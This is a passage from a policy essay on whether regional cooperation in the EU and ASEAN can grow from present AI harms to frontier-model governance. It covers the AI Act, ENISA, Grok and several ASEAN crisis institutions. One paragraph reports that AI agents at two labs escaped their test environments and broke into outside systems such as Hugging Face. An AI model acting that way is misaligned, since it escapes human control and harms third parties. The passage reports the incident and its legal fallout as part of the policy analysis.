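Moravcsik would explain most of this history by domestic interests and bargaining power rather than by momentum from one step to the next. In his account, as Schimmelfennig describes it in *European Integration (Theory) in Times of Crisis*, governments give power to common institutions when they need to make their promises to each other credible. On this view, the common market grew because it served exporters and farmers, Euratom stalled because France and others wanted their own programmes, and the disease centre got roughly the powers governments wanted it to have.

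Many of the facts fit both readings, so telling them apart requires cases in which governments started from similar disagreements but earlier cooperation had left them in different positions. Schimmelfennig finds such a pair in the euro crisis and the refugee crisis. In both, an outside shock exposed incomplete rules, governments fought over who should bear the burden, and parties hostile to the EU gained from public anger. Governments greatly deepened integration in the euro crisis but hardly did so in the refugee crisis.

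Schimmelfennig attributes the difference to the effects of earlier integration. Lenders had treated southern countries as safe because they used the euro, so northern banks held large southern debts. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS estimated that leaving the euro would cost a weaker member 40–50% of its annual output in the first year, and Germany 20–25%. The highest estimate of the cost of ending Schengen was about 0.2% a year. The European Central Bank could also act on its own, for instance by buying government bonds, while the EU's border and asylum agencies could do little without national consent.

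A follower of Moravcsik can answer that governments simply compared costs and acted on them. They did, but a large part of those costs existed only because of the euro, so earlier cooperation had changed what governments wanted, as Haas claimed it could. Webber, in *Trends in European political (dis)integration*, prefers a third explanation, that integration depends on whether a dominant state supports it. Germany's part in rescuing the euro fits this explanation well. The refugee crisis fits less well, because Germany could not get other members to agree to take more refugees.

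The history of the disease centre partly supports both sides. As Lindberg would have predicted, national epidemiologists and Commission staff, who already worked together, asked for a centre before SARS. But governments refused to give it binding powers in 2003 and again after a pandemic, which Moravcsik would have predicted.

The same comparison would be useful for AI. If leaving an agreement on scams would be no more damaging to a government after five years than after one, the agreement has created little of the pressure that saved the euro. Shared databases and joint investigations would make leaving somewhat more damaging, but nowhere near as damaging as leaving a shared currency.

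### Which European conditions AI diplomacy has

Scholars often point to features of Western Europe that made spillover easier there. AI diplomacy outside the EU has few of them.

| Condition | Example from Europe | AI diplomacy outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A commission that can propose laws | Drafted the disease centre before SARS | No equivalent |
| A court whose rulings bind governments | Widened the rights of EU citizens living in other member states | No equivalent for frontier AI |
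| Majority voting | Let governments adopt a refugee plan over objections | Rare, and ASEAN works by consensus |
| Package deals | Joined rescue loans to spending cuts | Open to any governments that want them |
| An outside security guarantee | NATO defended the six after the army plan failed | Covers American allies, but not relations between the United States and China |

Western Europe had most of these factors at once, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Euratom and Schengen help a little in separating them. Euratom had its own commission and shared a court and member states with the common market, but it still stalled, so these institutions are not enough when governments want to keep a technology to themselves. Schengen began as an agreement between five governments with no commission or court overseeing it, so a small group can start cooperating without those institutions.

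Even strong institutions have limits. In September 2015 a majority of governments outvoted four eastern members and ordered the relocation of refugees from Greece and Italy. Together with an earlier scheme, the plan covered up to 160,000 people, but by June 2017 governments had moved only about an eighth of that number. Court rulings can also provoke a backlash. Lisa Conant, cited by Jones and colleagues, finds that anger over the expanding rights of EU citizens helped the campaign for Britain to leave.

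Package deals are the easiest condition to copy in AI diplomacy. Without needing a new court, governments with few AI companies could offer to let others inspect their data centres in return for access to advanced models or help with testing them.

The security guarantee is much harder to copy. The six could leave defence out of their communities because the United States protected them from the Soviet Union, so failing to build a common army did not leave them defenceless. Countries that rely on American protection may similarly be able to leave the military uses of frontier AI out of their cooperation with each other. No stronger power protects the United States and China from each other, so neither can easily set those uses aside while they cooperate on the rest.

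## European Union law from cyber security and deepfakes to the most capable AI models

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a direct test of spillover. The European Commission drafted it for ordinary uses of AI, with a short passage on labelling deepfakes, and it now also places duties on the companies that build the most capable models. The EU's cyber security agency has changed in a similar way. It began in 2004 as a temporary body that advised on network security, and in September 2026 it was testing two frontier models.

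### How frontier models came into the AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and marking exams. Chatbots had to be identified as machines, and people who published deepfakes had to label them. Most other uses faced no new rules. A general-purpose model, which can write a poem or screen a job applicant, had no single use and so no clear place in the scheme.

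National governments, which amend EU laws in the Council, took up this gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested leaving out general-purpose systems unless someone put them to a regulated use. In 2022 France proposed covering them, and the Czech Republic, which chaired next, kept them in. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) quotes the Czech draft, under which the Commission would later adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, taking into account technical feasibility and how companies build on one another's products. The Council adopted its text unanimously in December 2022, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to influence the text.

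Governments made the change because a firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model cannot explain how the tool works, or correct its biases, without the developer's help. They therefore could not regulate the tool properly without also placing requirements on the developer. This is functional spillover much as Haas described it, and it meets Schmitter's condition that a known shortfall should come before the wider mandate. But in 2022 the governments were still thinking of hiring tools, and their argument did not require anyone to test whether a model could help make a pathogen.

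ChatGPT changed what politicians wanted from the bill. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 placed duties on developers of "foundation models", the general models that companies build other products on. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy, whatever their customers did with the model. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected and said they wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

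Under the compromise reached in December 2023, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, and developers of models with "systemic risk" must do more. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) summarises these extra duties as evaluating the risks, acting to reduce them, and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

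A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for every token (a fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and fall under the stricter rules. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can apply the stricter rules to an equally capable model below it.

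In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how developers can comply. Its measures include bringing in qualified outside evaluators. Signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that developers must now address. Central authority grew as the law covered more subjects. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while it shares enforcement of the bans and the labelling rules with national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor. Because scope and level both rose, this counts as spillover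 proper in Schmitter's table.

### Whether the rules would have passed alone

A separate bill on frontier models would probably have taken longer than its supporters had. The AI Act took 32 months to go from proposal to deal. If the Commission had proposed a new bill in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the same pace would have produced a deal in September 2025. Two months later, in November 2025, the Commission was proposing to delay parts of the AI Act.

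A bill that covered only foundation models would also have had more trouble getting enough votes. Four governments that represent more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population, so they would have needed only one ally to block such a bill. To block the AI Act, they would have had to give up two and a half years of work on rules they had mostly accepted, because Parliament would not drop its demands on foundation models.

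California offers a partial counterexample. In September 2025 it passed a law on frontier models that was separate from any wider AI bill. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it came a year after the governor vetoed a stricter version. The EU might well have passed a similar standalone law, though it would probably have come later than the AI Act's rules and required less of developers.

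The bill mattered, but this history supports the stepping-stone view less than it seems to. Nobody had enforced any part of the AI Act by 2023, so governments had gained no trust or experience from working together under it. They did have an open negotiation, officials who had spent two years learning about AI, and a package too valuable to abandon. A finished treaty on deepfakes would offer none of these unless its members could easily reopen it.

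The same thing happened in 2026 with a present harm. The AI Omnibus, a bill to delay parts of the Act, was already under consideration when users of the chatbot Grok began making sexual images of real people. Legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

### The cyber agency

The EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) started in 2004 with a five-year mandate. The EU extended the mandate in 2008, 2011 and 2013, each time for a fixed term, and made it permanent in 2019. The Commission had proposed the permanent mandate in September 2017, four months after WannaCry, but the existing mandate was due to expire in 2020, so a proposal was due anyway. The agency now maintains a European database of software flaws and runs the platform on which manufacturers report flaws that attackers are using.

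ENISA first became involved with frontier models after a scare over cyber security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos could beat humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. European governments worried about attacks and about not having access to the model themselves. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported in June that ENISA would be the first EU body to get access. By September the agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

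This is real use of an older institution, and companies gave access to ENISA partly because it already existed. But the agency's job is narrow. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission asks ENISA to help set criteria for who gets access to powerful models and to build, with the Commission's research centre, a platform on which hospitals, power companies and others can try out AI for defence. The plan was published in July after months of pressure from member states, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new Action Plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*.

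The plan says that the platform is not for checking whether models comply with the AI Act, because that "requires different skills and resources". The Commission intends to fund a separate European centre for evaluating models, which would start in 2027 and support the AI Office. ENISA can learn a lot about what Mythos does to a simulated power grid, but it cannot order Anthropic to make changes.

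The network of national CERTs has even less to do with frontier models. None of the plan's first six key actions gives it a task. If an AI model attacked a European hospital, the hospital would report the attack to its national cyber authorities, while the model's developer would report it to the AI Office, so each authority would have only part of the information. The plan encourages existing cyber groups to work with the board that coordinates the AI Act, though only "as appropriate".

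The best evidence that cyber skills spread further comes from the AI Office's staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that most people in the office's AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". That unit also has to deal with biological weapons and loss of control, so people trained in one present harm are working on the full range of frontier risks, even though the EU did not give their old agency that job. This could become a weakness if the office examines hacking more thoroughly than biology because more of its staff know how to. The new evaluation centre "must include cybersecurity", while the plan mentions biotechnology only as another area the centre should inform.

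### Staff, deadlines and definitions

The EU delays of 2025–2026 fell on the older rules and spared the newer frontier rules, the opposite of what should have happened if lock-in were strong in the EU.

| Rules in the AI Act | Original start | Start after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
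| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images without consent | None | December 2026 |

The rules on high-risk uses were the core of the 2021 proposal, but they will now start after the rules on frontier models, which legislators added later. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and those rules affect thousands of European firms, while the frontier rules affect a few mostly American companies. The order therefore does not show that governments care more about catastrophe than about unfair hiring. Still, the work on high-risk uses did not hold back the rules on frontier models.

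By mid-2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, of whom more than 40 worked in the safety unit. This ratio doesn't show whether work on present harms crowds out work on frontier risk, because some of the other staff promote European AI or fund research. The clearer problem is that the frontier side is small. The Next Web puts the enforcement team at 36 people in August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

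Hiring has also been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes an earlier period when the safety unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced an appointment when enforcement started. Private laboratories pay far more for the same people, which would make hiring difficult even if the EU did no work on deepfakes.

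Lock-in is easier to see in the law's definitions. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose mainly if it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that this leaves the status of ESM3, a model for designing proteins, unclear. Such a model might matter more for biological risk than many chatbots do. These criteria fit the products legislators were considering in 2023. The Commission could easily fix this, because the guidelines are not binding and it can revise them on its own.

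### Grok in Southeast Asia and in Europe

In the Grok episode, two regions handled the same present harm at the same time. Around the new year of 2026, users of Musk's social network X found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would undress people in photographs on request. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of child abuse images it produced at 23,000 or more.

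Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. They were the first countries to do so, according to Berry's *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (2026). The Philippines also blocked it. Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access by 26 January, after X agreed to safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia followed on 1 February. X gave Indonesia a written commitment, and the ministry threatened to suspend Grok again if it found violations, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

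Each of the three governments dealt with xAI separately and received its own promises. For example, xAI told the Philippines that it would exclude all pornographic content from the local version, as The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* reports. The blocks show that a mid-sized state can get a frontier developer's attention within three weeks. States could also block a dangerous model that a company offers online, but blocking would not help against a model that attacks from servers abroad. The three regulators also learned little from the blocks about how to examine a model.

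The EU was slower and aimed for something more binding. In late January the Commission opened an investigation under its Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms. Ten months later Vergnolle was still waiting for the result. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), a new ban requires companies to build in safeguards, such as tools that detect abuse, before they sell an AI system in the EU. Vergnolle doubts that the ban was needed, since X already had a duty to assess such risks and had left Grok out of three annual reports. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites a day after the ban took effect.

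In discussing the Grok affair, Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms in general, had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small is as worrying for biological weapons as for sexual images. An inquiry into a present harm can therefore reveal facts about a frontier developer that regulators would otherwise have had to ask for. Sharing these facts should be easy in the EU, where the same Commission department enforces both laws.

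The episode does not seem to have distracted the Commission from frontier models. In the same months it prepared the cyber action plan and the start of AI Act enforcement. On 3 December it also issued a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements, some of which used AI-made images of public figures. It had opened that case in April 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). If cases about frontier models take as long to reach a preliminary finding, companies will have replaced the models by that point.

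### The first cases on frontier models

Developers of models with systemic risk have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, order the developer to reduce the model's risks, have it withdrawn from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Since 10 August, a further regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, has set out how developers must give access and how the Commission chooses independent experts.

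The Commission used its new powers within about two months. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that full investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was studying the companies' replies.

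Whether the Act applies is in dispute, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on sale. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, cites the lawyer Barry Scannell. He doubts that a company has put an agent "into service" just because the agent escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official answered that the AI Office would leave testing alone, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face, which has European customers, as an example.

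The text of the Act gives some support to both sides, and a court could reasonably decide either way. Its exemption is broad but does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and its duties on systemic risk mention risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission's reading looks stronger for models that the company later sold in the EU than for experimental ones that it never released.

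The dispute arises because the law builds on EU product law, which mostly applies from the moment a company puts a product on the market. That makes sense for toys and medical devices, since a faulty toy harms nobody while it is still in the factory. A frontier model, however, can do damage before it reaches the market. Building on product law gave legislators rules for frontier models sooner, but it also locked them into a starting point that fits those models badly, a problem that would not show up in budgets or staff numbers.

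### One legal order and many states

A serious objection to drawing wider lessons from this is that the AI Act came out of EU institutions that sovereign states cooperating on scams do not have. If the Act had needed unanimity, France or Germany could have used a veto to remove the duties on frontier models in November 2023.

The burden of the rules also fell mostly on American companies. The two member states with the most promising AI developers were among the three that resisted the rules. Similar rules in the United States or China would bind the companies those countries count on for economic and military strength. Even within the EU, governments kept AI for military and national security purposes out of the Act. The history is therefore weak evidence that cooperation can spread to what Hoffmann called high politics.

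The effect of the binding powers themselves is harder to judge. ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release in September 2026, when the AI Act's powers were in force. Access to Mythos took five months, most of them before the powers took effect in August. But OpenAI had already offered the Commission access to an earlier model that spring, and Anthropic had agreed in principle in June, so the difference may be due to the companies rather than the powers. A Commission spokesperson had also warned Anthropic that once the powers started, the Commission would make sure to get access to Mythos if it needed to, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

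General-purpose models were added to the 2022 draft because common rules for AI products require information from the developers of the underlying models. Any other group of states that sets similar rules will need the same information. Other governments can copy the code of practice, and the Commission wants its criteria for access to serve as a basis for international cooperation. A regional group without the EU's market or its power to impose fines would have to rely more on the developers' goodwill.

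## Southeast Asian cooperation on haze, disasters, disease and financial crises

ASEAN cannot fine its members and has no court over them and no commission that proposes laws. Most governments that cooperate on AI's present harms work under similar limits, so ASEAN's record is a better guide for them than the EU's. Between 1997 and 2004 Southeast Asia went through a financial crisis, two years of severe smoke from forest fires, SARS and a tsunami, and its governments created new arrangements for cooperation after each.

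### How ASEAN decides

Five countries founded ASEAN in 1967, and it now has eleven members. Its charter, in force since 2008, bases decisions on consultation and consensus and requires members not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. If members cannot agree, or if one seriously breaks the rules, the question goes to their leaders, who also decide by consensus. A government that ignores an agreement therefore normally has a say in how ASEAN responds.

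ASEAN's secretariat in Jakarta has a few hundred staff, while the European Commission has about 32,000. Equal contributions from every member keep its budget small, since Laos pays as much as Singapore. Most ASEAN texts are non-binding declarations and plans. *ASEAN's principle of consensus*, from Vietnam's state radio service VOV World, presents all this as a method that includes gradual progress and "no direct criticism of other members".

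### Haze

Companies and farmers in Indonesia burn forest and peat to clear land, and in dry years the smoke reaches Singapore and Malaysia. The fires of 1997–98 burned nearly 100,000 square kilometres, mostly in Sumatra and Indonesian Borneo, according to Mongabay's *After 12 years, Indonesia finally ratifies transboundary haze agreement* (2014). ASEAN's members signed a treaty on haze in June 2002. It took effect in November 2003 without Indonesia, the source of most of the smoke. Indonesia's parliament did not approve it until September 2014.

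The treaty is binding but has no penalties, and members can send firefighters only if the country with the fires consents. Heilmann argued in *After Indonesia's Ratification* that these mechanisms were too weak to reduce haze much, and later events support that. Fires burned about 26,000 square kilometres in 2015, the year Indonesia's membership began. Fires in 2026 caused breathing problems for hundreds of thousands of people, and AsiaOne's *Indonesia's president ready to accept foreign assistance to combat fires* (2026) calls them the country's worst in more than a decade. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Singapore and Indonesia set up a task force to combat haze* (2026), calls them the worst on record. That is hard to reconcile with the Nusantara Atlas estimate it cites of nearly 8,960 square kilometres burned by the end of August, well below the 2015 total, although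 the season had months left.

El Niño, a weather pattern that dries out the region, made all three of these fire seasons worse, so they are reasonably comparable. The area burned in 2015 was about a quarter of the area burned in 1997–98, but the treaty is unlikely to explain the difference because Indonesia had only just joined.

Indonesia's ratification was supposed to let it ask its neighbours for help. In October 2026, Singapore and Malaysia offered help. After days of mixed signals, Indonesia's foreign minister said the president would accept, as Tehusijarana (2026) reported in *Indonesia ready to accept foreign firefighting assistance on haze, says foreign minister*. Within a week, the coordinating minister for security said Indonesia could manage alone, according to CNA's *Indonesia holds off on foreign help to fight forest fires* (2026), and Indonesia turned down Singapore's offer.

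Singapore made more progress by acting outside the treaty. In August 2014, before Indonesia had ratified the treaty, Singapore passed a law that lets it fine companies up to S$2 million for causing haze, even if they have no office in Singapore. In 2026 it sent warning letters to ten Indonesian companies, and that October the two governments set up a task force on enforcement. Singapore offered to share data on companies linked to the fires.

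The treaty also provided for a coordinating centre, which members have taken years to set up. They endorsed Indonesia as host in 2015 and agreed on terms in August 2023. ANTARA's *ASEAN inaugurates ACC THPC to combat haze pollution* describes an inauguration at the summit two weeks later. By December 2024 Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines had still not signed the founding agreement, according to The Star's *Indonesia pursuing transboundary haze control centre plan* (2024). Indonesia opened an office for the centre's secretariat in April 2026. That November Singapore's environment minister was still promising to help establish the centre, according to Herlina KD's *Singapore Will Push For Stronger Action Against Transboundary Haze as ASEAN Chair* (2026). Singapore had not yet ratified the agreement.

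An ASEAN agreement on frontier AI would start with the same gap, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which are not members.

### Disasters

The tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean, more than half of them in Indonesia. Seven months later, ASEAN's members signed a binding agreement on disaster management and emergency response. All of them had ratified it by late 2009, a far better record than the haze treaty's. In November 2011, they opened the ASEAN Coordinating Centre for Humanitarian Assistance (AHA Centre) in Jakarta.

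The AHA Centre monitors hazards, sends a trained assessment team and keeps relief goods in a warehouse in Malaysia. The goods go to the affected country's government, which distributes them. Members pay part of the cost, and outside partners such as Japan, Australia and the EU pay much of the rest. The work is modest but frequent because the region has floods, storms and earthquakes every year.

The centre first responded to a political crisis in Rakhine, the state in western Myanmar from which the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 2017. Myanmar's government was willing to accept ASEAN's help there. The assessment team went to Myanmar several times in 2018, and in 2019 it joined visits to the refugee camps to prepare for the refugees' return. The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2023) notes that no regional effort had yet returned the Rohingya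 safely.

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021. That April, ASEAN's leaders agreed on five points with the head of the junta, one of which assigned the AHA Centre to deliver humanitarian aid. The centre had staff and contacts in the country but no rules for working in a civil conflict. The Jakarta Post's *An ASEAN-led inconvenient approach to Myanmar crisis* (2021) described the centre as capable enough and attributed the problem to "the absence of a crisis mechanism". CSIS Indonesia's *Humanitarian Assistance Options for Myanmar* identified an advantage in using the centre, because the army seemed more cooperative when the AHA Centre was in charge, but also said that its mandate was unclear.

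Critics saw this cooperation as the problem. Progressive Voice (2021), a Myanmar rights group, objected that the people responsible for the crisis were also funding, approving and helping to deliver the aid. The United States chose not to send its aid through the centre. Myanmar Digital News describes the junta's role in the arrangement, crediting the success of the centre's needs assessments to "the fruitful support of the Myanmar Task Force", the junta's own body.

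Of the four cases, this is the clearest use of an old institution for a new and harder subject, and it involved staff, goods and a new assignment from heads of government. It is less clear what would have happened without the AHA Centre, but Cyclone Nargis offers an unusually good comparison. The cyclone left nearly 140,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar in May 2008, and the generals then in power kept most foreign relief workers out. ASEAN did not yet have the centre, and its disaster agreement was not in force, but within about three weeks it persuaded the generals to let in aid through a joint body with the United Nations. So ASEAN might well have gained access to Myanmar in 2021 without the centre, although it would have had fewer trained people to send.

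The centre also went back to its original work when Cyclone Mocha hit Rakhine in May 2023, sending the assessment team and helping to deliver relief. However, Frontier Myanmar's *Mocha should be a clarion call for international humanitarian actors* argues that relying too much on the junta for access hampered the whole international response.

### Disease

After SARS, the health ministries of ASEAN, China, Japan and South Korea started a joint programme on emerging infections. They later added a network for training field epidemiologists and another linking national emergency operations centres. Officials used these channels during COVID-19 to exchange case figures and risk assessments, but their governments closed borders and bought most of their vaccines separately. Think Global Health's *Putting the Pandemic Agreement Into Practice* reports that a regional fund bought some vaccines, including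 Pfizer vaccine for Thailand, and describes ASEAN's ability to respond to large crises as at an early stage.

Like the case of Europe's disease centre, this was an example of reusing health cooperation for another health problem. Europe's governments strengthened an existing agency after COVID-19, while ASEAN's announced on 12 November 2020 that they would found a new one, the ASEAN Centre for Public Health Emergencies and Emerging Diseases. Japan promised it $50 million.

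In 2022 health ministers planned to establish the centre by September, and Thailand held a "soft launch" that August. In July 2025 Thai diplomats were still pressing the other host countries to finish the founding agreement, according to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Thailand advocates for the conclusion of the Establishment Agreement* (2025). In May 2026 ASEAN's leaders welcomed the centre's "planned establishment", according to Manila Bulletin's *ASEAN pushes stronger regional healthcare, AI-driven health systems amid pandemic threats* (2026). By comparison, the EU's centre opened about two years after the Commission proposed it.

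Vietnam handles prevention, Indonesia detection, and Thailand outbreak response. This division probably made it easier to agree on where to put the centre, but it has made the centre harder to run. Thailand's Department of Disease Control, in *First time in ASEAN! OICDDC Unites All ACPHEED Pillars*, lists day-to-day coordination gaps, no shared data platform, and "ambiguous activation triggers", meaning it is unclear what kind of outbreak should activate the centre.

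Officials have partly worked around the missing signatures. In May 2026 staff from all three parts met in Phuket, with support from American and British health agencies, and agreed on a three-year plan that needs no new legal authority. They will meet every quarter, build a common data platform and agree on when to raise an alarm. This fits Lindberg's account of how officials get into the habit of solving problems together. But the plan is limited because the staff cannot give themselves a budget. Miyano, Nozaki and colleagues (2026), in *Regional health security architecture in ASEAN countries*, call lasting finance "paramount" because ASEAN has so little authority over money.

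### Currency swaps

In the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, investors pulled money out of Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea and their neighbours, and these countries' currencies collapsed. Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea borrowed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which demanded spending cuts and reforms that many people in the region still resent. In 2000 ASEAN, China, Japan and South Korea (together called ASEAN+3) launched the Chiang Mai Initiative, in which pairs of central banks promised to lend each other foreign currency in a crisis.

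In 2010 the members merged their bilateral promises into a single pool of $120 billion in pledges, which they later doubled to $240 billion. China and Japan each pledged $76.8 billion of that, South Korea $38.4 billion and the ASEAN members $48 billion between them. A two-thirds majority, weighted largely by contributions, can approve a loan without consensus. GlobalCapital's *Asia flexes muscle with crisis fund boost* reported that when ministers agreed on the doubling in 2012, South Korea's finance minister said the pool might be used for the first time within months.

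No member has ever drawn on the region's emergency fund, the Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralisation. AMRO (2026), the Singapore-based office that monitors the region's economies for the fund, attributes this partly to the region's resilience and partly to other sources of help. It adds that European and Latin American governments also left their regional funds' pandemic credit lines unused. A fund can be useful without lending if its existence reassures investors. But some members wanted dollars in 2008 and 2020, and both times South Korea and Singapore arranged swap lines with the US Federal Reserve instead.

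The terms help to explain why. A member may borrow only 40% of its maximum unless it also has an IMF programme, which is what the scheme's founders had hoped to avoid. Each of the five largest Southeast Asian economies in the original scheme has pledged about $9.1 billion and can borrow up to 2.5 times that:

2.5 × $9.1 billion = $22.8 billion

0.4 × $22.8 billion = $9.1 billion

Without the IMF, Indonesia or Thailand can borrow only as much as it has pledged to lend to others. Members have also only pledged their contributions to the pool. They keep their reserves at home until another member asks for a loan, and they are still discussing whether to pay in capital.

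A new facility for urgent needs took effect on 11 November 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Revised regional currency swap arrangement takes effect* (2026). It lends without policy conditions after sudden shocks, which *Asean+3 expands access to mutual swap line* (Thomson, 2026) reports can include natural disasters and pandemics. This is spillover in the scheme's mandate, from financial crises to two other kinds of emergency, but the scheme has not yet lent any money.

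The finance officials have also taken on other work. In late November 2026 they agreed to look for ways to connect their countries' payment systems and align their rules on digital assets, according to AsiaOne's *China, Japan, South Korea and ASEAN launch talks on digital payments* (2026). AMRO will host the programme. Although nobody requests the loans AMRO prepares for, its economists, regular meetings and the trust of 13 finance ministries were enough for it to take on a related subject.

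### What separated the four

| Case | Money | Whose consent it needs | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze treaty | Little of its own | Indonesia's, for help with its fires | None beyond haze, and Indonesia declined help in 2026 |
| AHA Centre | Members and outside partners | The affected government's | Cyclones, Rakhine, Myanmar after the coup |
| Disease networks and centre | $50 million from Japan for the centre | All members', to found the centre | Networks used in COVID-19, centre unfinished |
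| Currency swaps | $240 billion in pledges | The borrower's, then a majority of lenders | No loans, but a new programme on payments |

Funding does not explain the pattern. The largest fund has made no loans, and there is no signed agreement on the disease centre despite Japan's $50 million. Legal force does not explain it either, because the haze and disaster agreements are both binding on their members.

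Having staff with regular work better explains why some institutions could take on new subjects. The AHA Centre and AMRO both did so, and both had staff whose ordinary duties kept them in touch with governments. The haze centre never had such staff, so it had no capacity to reuse. Regular work similarly helped the European Medicines Agency do well in the pandemic.

Whether governments had a better option also mattered. A country short of dollars could go to the Federal Reserve, which is faster and asks for less. Myanmar's generals had fewer alternatives because they distrusted most other outsiders. If an AI model attacks hospitals in Southeast Asia, ministers will probably call the developer or Washington first. They will turn to a regional body only if it can offer something those two cannot, such as a shared record of what the model did in each country.

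ASEAN cooperation can go only as far as the members involved consent to. The AHA Centre could work in Myanmar because the army let it in, and it could not have stayed if it had treated the army as the cause of the emergency. The need for consent is less of an obstacle to responding to an AI disaster, since most governments would welcome help if their hospitals lost power. It is a much greater obstacle to prevention, because someone has to restrain the country or company that creates the danger, which ASEAN has failed to do with haze.

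### Whether informality builds trust

Scholars have argued for decades about what ASEAN's methods achieve. The political scientist Amitav Acharya holds that years of consultation without public blame gave former enemies common habits of restraint, which helped prevent war between members. David Martin Jones and Michael Smith answered in 2007 that ASEAN was "making process, not progress", with ever more meetings and little change in what governments did. Angeles and Yusingco note in *ASEAN Charter* that much of the criticism of ASEAN has concerned consensus and non-interference.

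The evidence from Myanmar partly supports each side. In 2008 the generals admitted ASEAN while refusing most others, as one would expect if Acharya is right. ASEAN can also bend its rules, as it did in October 2021 when it excluded the junta's leader from its summit. But it has not persuaded the army to take back the Rohingya safely or to stop the war.

The record on haze supports the sceptics more. After more than twenty years of meetings under the treaty, Indonesia would not accept firefighters from its neighbours in one of its worst seasons, and Singapore relied on its own law and a bilateral deal. Part of the difference is that disaster relief mostly involves a government accepting help, while the haze treaty requires it to stop companies from doing something profitable. Rules on frontier models would also require governments to restrain companies in this way.

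## Southeast Asian cooperation on cyber attacks, scams, deepfakes and AI safety

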